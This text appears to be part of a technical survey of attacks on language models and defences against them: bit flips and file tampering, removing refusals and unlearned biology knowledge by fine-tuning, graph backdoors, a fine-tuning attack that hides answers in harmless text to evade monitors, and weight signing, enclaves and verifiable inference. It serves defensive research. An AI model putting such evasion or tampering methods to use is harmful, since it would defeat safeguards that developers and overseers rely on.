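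Both defences try to limit the effect of a bit flip, so an attacker can look for flips that still work. The operator can avoid this problem by comparing a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit flips, with the hash of a known good copy. LM-Fix, a detection system for language models, uses a check that needs less computation. It runs a short fixed input through the model, compares the results with stored ones and repairs the affected weights without reloading the whole model. This check can miss a flip that barely changes those results, which a full hash would catch.

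Checking weights as they load from disk will catch a damaged file, but not a bit that flips an hour later. To catch that, the operator has to keep checking the weights in GPU memory. Reloading the model from a clean file every few hours would also limit how long any flip lasts. Neither measure is reliable against an attacker with the access GPUBreach provides, who could restore the original weights before each check or alter the code that does the checking.

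### Faults in the cache

The KV cache sits in the same memory as the weights, and flipping a bit there can have just as large an effect. Suppose one number in a stored key adds 0.001 to a token's attention score. If the number's highest exponent bit flips, it adds about 65 instead. After the softmax, that token receives almost all of the attention in this part of the model, leaving very little for the rest of the conversation. If the number's contribution was negative, the token receives almost no attention.

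Such a fault lasts only as long as the cache entry. It can affect several users if the server reuses the entry for them, as in the cache reuse attacks described earlier. But an attacker who wants a lasting effect would do better to flip a bit in a weight, since cache entries move around and soon disappear.

The tables that record where cache entries are stored may be a better target. Serving programs such as vLLM divide the cache into numbered blocks and list which blocks belong to each conversation. A single bit flip in a block number can turn block 5 (0101 in binary) into block 13 (1101), and the model may then read part of another customer's conversation as if it belonged to this one. GPUBreach flipped bits in a lower-level table, the card's own page tables. It did not attack a KV cache, but the access it gained covers all of the card's memory, including any cache stored there.

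ECC protects the weights, the cache and the cache's tables, while a hash of the weights covers only the weights. The cache also changes with every token, so there is no fixed good copy to compare it with.

### Tampered files

An attacker who can edit the model file can change as many weights as they like, without relying on faulty memory cells. For example, they could remove the refusal direction or plant a backdoor before anyone deploys the model.

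Yan and colleagues flipped bits in different parts of GGUF files, a common format for running models on ordinary computers, which stores a header and metadata alongside the weights. Flips in the header or metadata reduced accuracy to zero and produced none of the behaviours they were looking for, as would be expected if the model no longer loaded. Flips in the weights had more varied effects. Those in the attention layers most often led to harmful content, and those in the table that turns tokens into activations most often led to factual errors.

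Some formats also store the computational graph, the list of operations that the model performs. An attacker can add operations that detect a trigger and change the activations when it appears. ShadowLogic, an attack of this kind on language models, succeeded about 60% of the time. The original weights can stay unchanged, so the operator has to check the whole file, including the graph. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor, because training changes only the weights.

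An attacker can also exploit the software that loads the model file. In 2024, the security company Wiz described a flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, that let an attacker who could reach the server overwrite files on it. The attacker could then replace a model or change the program that runs it. Updating the software and keeping it off the public internet would protect better against such an attacker than any defence against Rowhammer.

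A hash check at loading catches changes made after the publisher computed the hash. It doesn't help if the publisher is malicious, or if the attacker can replace both the file and the hash. Signatures help only in the second case.

### Who could get this access?

A customer of the hosted assistant who can only send messages and upload adapters can't use Rowhammer, because the published GPU attacks require the attacker to run their own program on the card. Operators who rent time on a shared workstation card with GDDR6 memory and ECC off are the most exposed. Any user of a shared workstation who can run GPU programs could also try to take over the machine. The largest AI services mostly run on data-centre cards with HBM memory, and none of these studies caused a bit flip on those cards. However, a failed attack is weak evidence that a card is safe, because GPUThor found thousands of times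 as many flips as GPUHammer had found on the same model of card about a year earlier.

Someone who wants forbidden answers from an open model can edit their own copy, which is far easier than flipping bits in someone else's. Bit flips make more sense for an attacker who wants to sabotage a competitor's service or give its users false answers. That attacker would have to share a card with the victim and find bits they can flip to get the effect they want.

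Far more people could tamper with a weight file than could flip bits in memory. They include dishonest publishers, account thieves, staff at the company that stores the files, and anyone who finds a flaw in the loading software. They don't need a particular graphics card, and one altered file can reach everyone who downloads it. For most operators, tampered files are therefore a more urgent problem than flipped bits.

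## What happens when the attacker holds all the weights?

Someone with a complete copy of a model can change any weight or activation and send any prompt. They also choose the software that runs it, so they can leave out the filters and monitors that a hosted service would add. On their own copy, they can do everything that a prompt writer, an adapter maker or someone who flips bits could do.

Most attackers who hold all the weights downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. Others could steal the weights or get them through a leak. In either case, the developer can't take them back. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI could withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but it can't recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a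 month. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a corrected version helps only if the people running the model choose to install it. The team is from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models.

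Editing a private copy of the weights doesn't affect other copies, but having one helps an attacker prepare other attacks, such as bit flips that jailbreak the model or strings that poison a shared cache. If a company's weights leak, its hosted service therefore faces better-prepared attackers.

### Eight attempts to remove knowledge

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, so an attacker who removes the refusal gets the knowledge. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove the knowledge itself. Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B. They saved eight versions for each method and added one public model, for a total of 65. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons and on which guessing scores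 25%.

They then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven attacks. Five changed only the input, using adversarial text found by automated search, text from another language model, or a handwritten prompt. The other six tampered with the model. Two disturbed its activations, one deleted 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it on either harmless encyclopedia text or biology papers.

The table shows the version of each method that best balanced removing the knowledge with keeping the model useful. The last column scores conversation quality out of 10.

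| Method | What the training does | Accuracy, no attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| GradDiff | Raises the loss on hazardous text | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | Disrupts activations on hazardous text | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU + LAT | Does the same while an adversary disturbs the activations | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
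| RepNoise | Pushes activations towards random noise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | Imitates a model that doesn't know the subject | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RR | Makes activations perpendicular to the original ones | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | Removes activation directions that hazardous text relies on | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

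The balance is a single score,

[(K − K′) − (U − U′)] / (K − 0.25),

where K and K′ are accuracy on the hazardous questions before and after unlearning, and U and U′ are general ability. Half of U comes from conversation quality and half from two knowledge tests. RR removed 44 points of hazardous knowledge and cost 1 point of general ability, so it scored (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96. TAR removed 42 points but cost 38, and scored 0.09.

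Input attacks recovered at most 14 points from any of the eight models. Tampering restored seven of them to between 57% and 71%, close to the original model's score. TAR stayed at 36%, but it often couldn't write fluent text, so its resistance has little practical value.

Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning took 16 steps or fewer, although they also list runs of 25 and 50 steps. The discrepancy hardly matters, because a single step on 64 passages from non-hazardous biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. A model could hardly learn dangerous virology from one step on harmless text, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

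They also attacked nine versions of Llama 3 8B that other groups had released. Eight were trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth was an uncensored model trained to comply with any request. Tampering weakened all the safety training they tested.

### What the attacks have in common

Even when two attackers can't be ranked by the changes they can make, measurements can show whether a model that resists one tends to resist the other. Che and colleagues arranged their unlearning results in a grid of 65 models by 11 attacks, where each entry recorded how much the attack raised that model's accuracy.

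Principal component analysis can show whether a few combinations of the 11 attack results account for most of the differences between models. Here, three combinations explained 89% of the variation. If the attacks exploited unrelated weaknesses and their results varied equally, three combinations would explain about 27% (3/11), and describing a model's robustness would take all 11 results.

The first combination mostly separated fine-tuning on biology papers from everything else. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text behaved much like prompt attacks that don't use gradients. The 89% probably overstates how alike the weaker attacks are. The calculation did not rescale the columns, so an attack that raises accuracy by 40 points in some models and not at all in others contributes far more variation than one that never adds more than five points.

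Fine-tuning was also usually the stronger attack. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five input attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an input attack that the defence developers had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it in 60 of the 65 models.

Tampering tests can therefore help a company that never releases its weights. They give a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might achieve, and they took far less computing than the automated prompt searches. They also modestly improved predictions of how successful the worst input attack would be. When some of the four test results used as predictors came from tampering tests, the correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

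### Does surviving tampering mean surviving prompts?

A model that withstood everything an attacker with the weights could do would also withstand input attacks, since that attacker can simply type prompts. But researchers can only try a few edits, and a model that withstands three fine-tuning runs could still be jailbroken. Inferring resistance to input attacks from resistance to the tested edits failed for one model in 65 with the known input attacks and for five with the institute's.

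This result may hold less often for other models and subjects. All 65 models descend from Llama 3 8B, and the eight versions from each unlearning method resemble one another, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests. They also cover only one subject. When Che and colleagues switched to the UK institute's biology test, tampering results did little to predict how the models would do on it. Among the nine refusal models, fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks, but nine models were too few to establish a correlation.

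A defence that survives one kind of tampering may not survive another. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and SEAM. SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. They used two attacks that required no fine-tuning. One started the model's answer with an agreeable phrase, and the other removed a refusal direction from the weights of a single layer.

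| Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench | No attack | Agreeable opening | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |

The last column counts a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. This makes little difference for SEAM, where one version chosen in advance reached 84%. The figures for TAR are less certain, because Kuo and colleagues report two success rates, 33% and 77%, for the same edit on HarmBench. The opening phrase added little, which fits the finding that input attacks are usually weaker. A defender who had tested only fine-tuning would have missed a weight edit that needs far fewer resources.

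### Twenty-one models and nine threats

A tampering attack can fail because the attacker chose poor settings, and a defence's developer has little reason to look for better ones. For *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore ran an automated search over 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Eight of their nine attacks fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless data. The ninth disturbs the activations that represent the prompt.

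StrongREJECT scored answers from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. An attack counted only if it lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by 10% or less. Without that limit, the search can select settings that badly damage the model. Qwen3 8B, for instance, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro under the settings that made it look most harmful.

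For every model, at least one attack pushed harmfulness above 0.74. For 14 of the 21 models, the most effective attack was training on harmful requests that already contained a jailbreak. This attack averaged 0.84, slightly above the 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.

Undefended Llama 3 8B reached a harmfulness score of 0.88 in the worst case. TAR lowered this to 0.76, but the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. CRL, another defence, kept the model's abilities and partly protected it from harmless fine-tuning. Average harmfulness afterwards was 0.26, compared with 0.35 without CRL. It made almost no difference against malicious attacks.

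Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three 8B models themselves. Two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10% but left harmfulness at 0.70 or more. Four others left average harmfulness on two of the models within 0.04 of the undefended level.

Some defences did work against a weaker attacker, who could train for at most 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. A hosted fine-tuning service could enforce limits like these, but someone who holds the weights can ignore them. Against full-strength fine-tuning, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with both defences in this test, whatever their settings.

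Larger models were no safer in a few preliminary runs. Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 after fine-tuning with a harmful adapter, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

### When the attacker keeps training

Developers have to build a defence before release, while an attacker can decide afterwards how long to train. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences and found that each prepares for a limited attacker. One common design simulates an attack during training and minimises

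L(θ) + λR(θ′),

where L is the usual loss for safe and useful answers, θ′ is what the weights θ become after a short simulated attack, R penalises harmful behaviour at that point, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The training makes the model safe at θ′, but a real attacker can go well beyond it. Other designs protect a limited region around θ, scramble the activations that harmful answers depend on, or try to make harmful training destroy the model's abilities.

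Six defences were tested on four models at three learning rates (step sizes). Each attack trained the model on 9,000 harmful examples, going through them three times. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.37 on StrongREJECT's scale. That count includes even tiny increases, so it hides differences between the defences. VAA kept harmfulness low throughout on Zephyr 7B, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, however, all six defended models finished with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

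Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the attacker's learning rate. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned a TAR-protected model to recover hazardous biology knowledge. Accuracy was still 31% after 510 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but it reached 61% after about 126 steps at five times that rate.

One defence slows training without changing the model's answers. It greatly enlarges part of a weight matrix, which increases the curvature of the loss and forces an attacker to take smaller steps to keep training stable. An added layer cancels the effect on the output. However, an attacker who knows enough can provably undo this whole class of defences by making the model larger, and the resources needed grow only in proportion to the model's size. Slowing training can therefore help against accidental misuse,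 but a motivated attacker may get around it.

A newer defence, PATCHER, simulates a much longer attack and reuses the resulting change in weights for many rounds of training, which keeps the computation manageable. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports tests mainly on a model with 1.5 billion weights. After fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, the protected model answered 18% of AdvBench requests, compared with 56% for ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on another, which an attacker could choose instead, it answered 71%, compared with 76%.

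### Leaving the knowledge out

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer could try leaving it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A gentler version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which could restore them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

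The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology papers, over ten times more than the best methods applied after training withstood. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, the same kind of defence as RR.

But when a passage containing the answer was in the prompt, the filtered models used it and answered well. This is the clearest case of a defense that survives tampering but not prompts. Circuit breaking stopped models from using such passages but did not survive fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues found that combining filtering and circuit breaking protected against more attacks, but no model they tested withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the answer.

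Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute how much of this resistance comes from missing knowledge. Multiplying the weights that produce the queries q by α and dividing those that produce the keys k by α leaves every attention score the same, because

(αq)ᵀ(k/α) = qᵀk.

The model gives the same answers but trains differently. Relative to the original weights, a plain gradient step now changes the query weights 1/α² times as much and the key weights α² times as much. With α = 8, those factors are 1/64 and 64.

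They applied this to the *Deep Ignorance* models and fine-tuned them on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original scale | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original scale | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, α = 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, α = 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling takes one pass over the weights and no training. It closed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on the training questions and more than half of the gap on held-out ones, which are the better measure of recovered knowledge. It could also make the unfiltered model learn as slowly as the filtered one. The paper's introduction calls the original resistance an artefact of how the weights were scaled, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The test used three runs and far fewer steps than the original attack. The main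 comparison also rescales the filtered model for speed but leaves the unfiltered one alone, whereas a fair test would give each model its fastest scaling. The paper's discussion section is milder and accepts that filtering can still slow an attack.

How well filtering works also seems to depend on the subject and on how developers do it. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss. They suggest that it works better for whole technical fields than for habits such as toxicity, and that nobody yet knows how well it would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

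### Is tamper resistance worth pursuing?

Supporters and critics of tamper resistance largely agree about how well current methods work. Casper and colleagues, who want more research on it, note that developers often report that their methods resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while independent tests find that the best methods withstand several hundred training steps. They also accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the practical goal is to make undoing it burdensome.

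One reason to try to protect the weights is that some people remove safeguards by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own records could weaken the model's refusals without noticing, and a defence that survives harmless training would prevent this. Some malicious users also lack the skill, data or hardware for a long attack. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models already take substantial computing and expertise to fine-tune and run, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. Users can also delete any external filter, so protection inside the weights is one of the few kinds a developer can still offer after release.

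The main objection is that the extra time and money an attacker needs may be too little to matter. According to Casper and colleagues, even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest attack on the filtered models took 17 hours on two graphics cards, so nobody knows how those models would hold up against a week-long attack.

Sharing weakens the cost argument further, because the cost of removing a safeguard can be spread over everyone who uses the result. A defence that raised that cost from $100 to $10,000 would deter many people acting alone, but if one group paid it and 1,000 people used the result, the cost would be $10 per person. Raising the cost helps most when attackers keep their altered models to themselves or when few people have the hardware to run them.

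Weak defences can also do harm if developers rely on them when deciding what to release. Zloczower and colleagues warn against treating current methods as durable protection, and Casper and colleagues worry that poor tests reward superficial safeguards. *Fool's Gold* (2026) argues for planning for defences to fail, by controlling what a model reveals once someone has removed its refusals and not only trying to preserve those refusals.

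The evidence supports using tamper resistance to reduce accidents and casual misuse, but not as a reason to release a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. To decide whether to release a model, a developer has to measure what it can do after an attacker has modified it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says that worst-case assessments of open models require testing them under malicious fine-tuning. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

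Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open models act on warning signs at lower levels of dangerous capability than they would for a hosted model, because they can't add protections later. Tests for these capabilities should also combine fine-tuning with access to relevant documents, since an attacker with the weights can use both.

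## Which defences assume which attackers?

Every defence relies on the attacker not controlling something, such as a filter, the weights, a signing key or a set of private test questions. A filter, for example, may work well against a customer who can only type messages, even though someone running an open model can delete it.

In the table, "held" means that the best attack in the cited tests gained no more than about ten percentage points, or got past the defence no more than about one time in ten. "Failed" means that at least one tested attack did better. "Untested" means that none of the studies cited so far tested the combination, though others may have. "Outside" means that the defence isn't meant to stop that attacker.

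| Defence | What the attacker must not control | Messages | Activations | Adapter | Training text | Rewards | Bit flips | Full write access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | The filter and the server that applies it | Failed | Untested | Failed | Failed | Untested | Untested | Outside |
| Refusal training | Weights and activations | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
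| Latent adversarial training, circuit breakers | Weights | Held | Held | Failed | Failed | Untested | Untested | Failed |
| Moderation of training data | A way to make harmful data look harmless | Outside | Failed | Outside | Failed | Untested | Outside | Outside |
| Adapter checks | The test phrases, and which adapters run together | Outside | Outside | Failed | Untested | Untested | Outside | Outside |
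| Perplexity-shift detection | The private questions and the training loss | Outside | Outside | Untested | Held | Untested | Outside | Outside |
| Feedback filtering | The rule that decides which rewards count | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Failed | Outside | Outside |
| Signing and hashing | The signing key, and the files before signing | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Failed |
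| Hardware enclaves | The chip, its keys and the software it measures | Outside | Failed | Outside | Outside | Outside | Untested | Failed |
| Verifiable inference | The setup secrets and the choice of checks | Outside | Held | Outside | Outside | Outside | Untested | Held |
| Tamper-resistant training | The means to train for longer than the defence expects | Held | Failed | Failed | Failed | Untested | Untested | Failed |

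Every type of attacker in the table has defeated refusal training, using prompt attacks, steering vectors, adapters, a few training steps, training on a customer's reward function, flipped bits or direct weight edits.

A filter is usually separate from the model it protects, so changing the model doesn't disable it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a guard model that classifies prompts and answers. The guard cut the success rate of an automated prompt search from 74% to 3%. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, got past the guard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. The failure listed for filters in the adapter column comes from Lelle, whose backdoor was in the filter itself.

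*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that training-data moderation failed to stop. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a model to answer harmful multiple-choice questions in harmless-looking text. For example, a model could learn to describe a flower in one of four ways, each standing for an answer from A to D. Every training example and every later answer is harmless on its own, so neither data moderation nor output monitoring detects the code. The attack also evaded an improved monitor that had caught other fine-tuning attacks. The failure in the activations column is that an automated screen missed nearly all the poisoned texts used to create a steering vector.

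Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that adapter checks can detect familiar backdoors very well. However, colluding adapters passed a check of their weights. Perplexity-shift detection caught every attack in its tests, but none of those attacks was designed to evade it. One of the two feedback filters tested failed against prompts that paired a harmful request with a maths problem, and the other could miss up to about 30% of harmful scoring.

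Tamper-resistant training is marked "held" against messages mainly because models trained with TAR resisted prompts, though they often couldn't produce fluent text. The failure in the activations column is inferred from a weight edit that removes a refusal direction, since an attacker who can rewrite a layer's output can get the same effect.

### Training on disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training adds a disturbance δ to the model's activations h during training. An automated adversary chooses the most harmful δ up to a size ε, and the training then adjusts the weights θ so that the model behaves safely anyway. The objective is

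min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h + δ; θ) ],

where L is the loss for safe answers. If different jailbreaks disturb the activations in similar ways, a model that withstands the worst δ should also withstand prompts that nobody has thought of yet. But the developer fixes ε in advance, and a customer who sets the strength of a steering vector may exceed it.

Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, compare the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. On harmful text, the training reduces

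max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)),

until the new activations are perpendicular to the old ones. On ordinary text, it instead reduces the distance ‖h_new − h_old‖, so the model keeps its abilities. If a jailbreak gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the later layers receive activations they can't use, and the answer falls apart.

When Che and colleagues used both methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, prompts recovered little of it, but tampering recovered most. Both defences change the weights, and further training can reverse those changes.

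The "held" for activations is weaker evidence. Hossain and colleagues found that disturbing the activations that represent the prompt had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion weights in general, so the defences may explain little of the result. Monitors that read activations also assume unmodified weights, because changing the weights can alter the pattern a monitor detects.

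### What a signature proves

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign a model. The publisher computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. The user recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If an attacker changes a file, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and if they also update the manifest, the signature check fails.

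A valid signature identifies the signer and confirms that the listed files have not changed since signing. It doesn't cover anything that happened earlier. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its catalogue, so a model backdoored during training would still carry a valid signature.

Publishers can also leave files out of the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack through the templates that format a user's message for the model. Publishers commonly sign the weights but not the templates, so the attack succeeded without breaking a signature. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack.

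### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds. NVIDIA's version extends this protection to the graphics card and encrypts the connection between the card and the processor, so someone who controls the host can't read or alter the weights, activations or KV cache.

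Attestation lets a distant customer check what is running before trusting it. The hardware measures the software as it loads and signs the result. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how this works on an NVIDIA card:

1. The card leaves the factory with a secret fused into its hardware.
2. It combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports, so different firmware produces a different key.
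3. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, which confirms that the card is genuine.
4. The verifier reads a signed report that identifies the card's firmware and driver.

Hardware attestation identifies a particular model only if the software that the hardware measures also checks the hash of the model's weights. The measurement describes that software only as it was at launch.

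*AttestLLM* (2025) checks models on phones and similar devices while they run. The developer hides a watermark in each layer. The enclave periodically tests a random selection of layers and blocks the model unless it recovers their watermarks perfectly. A legitimate weight update could also damage a watermark and cause the device to block the model.

Full enclaves now add fairly little overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. It adds that designers have achieved low overheads partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. Customers also have to trust the chip maker, because everything else depends on its keys and firmware.

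### A weakness in partly shielded inference

Some systems use an enclave only to keep the secrets and do the small calculations, while an ordinary, untrusted graphics card does the large matrix multiplications. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that a common shortcut breaks such systems even if the enclave is perfect.

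The shortcut appears in systems that test whether the card is returning correct results. For a layer that computes a linear function F, the enclave chooses ten secret vectors m₁ to m₁₀ in advance and stores F(m₁) to F(m₁₀). With each batch of real activations, it sends the card a test vector

m′ = α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + … + α₁₀m₁₀,

with new random coefficients each time. Because F is linear, the correct result is α₁F(m₁) + … + α₁₀F(m₁₀), which the enclave can compute almost for free. The card shouldn't be able to tell which vector is the test.

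But every test vector lies in the same secret ten-dimensional subspace, while the activations have thousands of dimensions. Suppose an attacker who controls the card records two groups of batches, each containing at least ten test vectors. The vectors in each group span a space that includes the secret subspace and that group's real activations. If the real activations differ enough between the groups, the two spaces share only the secret subspace, and the attacker can compute it. The attacker can then answer the tests correctly while falsifying everything else.

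The same kind of reuse breaks systems that scramble the weights to keep them secret. Saini and colleagues recovered one layer's secrets from Llama 3 8B in about six minutes, and the attack also worked on models with up to 405 billion weights. Truly random vectors would remove the weakness, but the enclave would have to do the large multiplications itself.

A newer design, in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), has the enclave verify the card's attention results before using them. It relies on existing methods for the linear layers, so it would have the same weakness if those methods reuse fixed secrets.

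### Checking the computation itself

Verifiable inference lets a customer check a server's work without trusting its hardware. In Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, the dishonest party is the server, which may disturb the weights or activations, run a cheaper model or alter the answer. The check has five steps:

1. A trusted party generates public parameters from secret numbers, which must stay secret, and publishes the parameters and the model's weights.
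2. The server answers the request, fits a polynomial f through the activations, and sends the client a commitment. This is a short value that binds the server to f.
3. The client then chooses which layers and entries to check.
4. The server reveals those entries, with a proof that each one matches the commitment.
5. The client recomputes each entry from the published weights and the committed inputs, and accepts small differences.

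The proof in the fourth step uses the fact that f(ω) = y exactly when f(X) − y is divisible by X − ω. Take f(X) = X² + 1 and ω = 2, so the true value is 5. Then f(X) − 5 = X² − 4 = (X + 2)(X − 2), which is divisible by X − 2. If the server claimed 6, it would have to divide X² − 5 by X − 2, which leaves a remainder. The client can check this division at a secret point without learning f. The actual scheme uses polynomials in several variables because they are faster to fit. For 4,096 values, moving from one variable to two cut the time from 4.1 seconds to 0.125.

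On a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, the server took 98.6 milliseconds to produce the proof, about 1% of the time it took to answer. The client needed 12 milliseconds and no graphics card. The method detected 96% of attacks, compared with 83% for an earlier method that has to rerun the model. A third method, which proves every operation, detected all the attacks but took 803 seconds per proof.

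Checking only a sample leaves gaps. If the client checks a tampered layer with probability p, a share ρ of that layer's entries is wrong, and the client samples k entries, the chance of catching the tampering there is

p[1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ].

With p = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and k = 20, this chance is 44%. But a flipped bit in the last matrix of a block may make only one of 4,096 outputs wrong, which would lower the chance to 0.24%. The experiments disturbed whole layers, so their 96% figure does not apply to attacks that flip a few bits.

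The server may also know how the client picks layers. If the client always checks the layers that matter most, a server can tamper with the others and never get caught. Such tampering often doesn't change the output, though. Baser and colleagues found that only 4% of attacks both escaped detection and changed the output under this strategy, compared with 11% when the client picked layers at random.

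The client needs the published weights for these checks, so the method doesn't suit companies that keep theirs secret. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead has the provider publish a commitment to its weights, hidden instructions and sampling rule, then keep all three secret while proving random samples of the computation. By default, its detection guarantee applies only if at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens are wrong. With 105 samples, a provider at that limit escapes with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵ per attempt, so even across 2⁶⁴ attempts its chance of escaping is only about 2⁻⁴¹. Lowering the limit to a tenth requires 691 samples for each of three kinds of check and makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. Proofs already take about seven and a half minutes for a model with 0.6 billion weights.

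These limits suit the cheating Song mainly considers, such as substituting a smaller model to save money. But an attacker who changes a few weights to remove refusals could stay far below these limits.

### When the weights are meant to change

Signing, attestation and verifiable inference can all help prove that the approved weights ran. This proof is useful when one set of weights serves everyone for months. It is much less informative about the hosted assistant, whose operator expects the weights to change.

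If a customer uploads a malicious adapter and the server keeps it separate from the base weights, the base file still has the right hash even though the adapter affects the model's answers. Signing the adapter would not make it safer.

Test-time training is harder to fit into these methods. If the client checks the answer against the original weights, the check can reject an honest server for doing what the company intended. If the client checks against the temporary weights, it accepts whatever the attacker's text produced. The server could also prove that it carried out the training correctly, but in the attacks by Antonelli and colleagues it does carry out the training correctly, so the proof would be valid and the model would still answer the harmful request.

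A model that learns from ratings needs a new signature after every update. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes measuring and signing only the weights that changed, which would reduce the computation needed for frequent updates. The paper acknowledges that checking the model alone may not reveal poisoned training data. A signed history would still help the company return to an earlier version once it noticed the damage.

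### Removing trust from the hosted assistant

Suppose the company that runs the assistant uses every defence in the table. In each row below, the company stops trusting one group but still trusts the others.

| The company stops trusting | Protections that lose their basis | Protections that remain |
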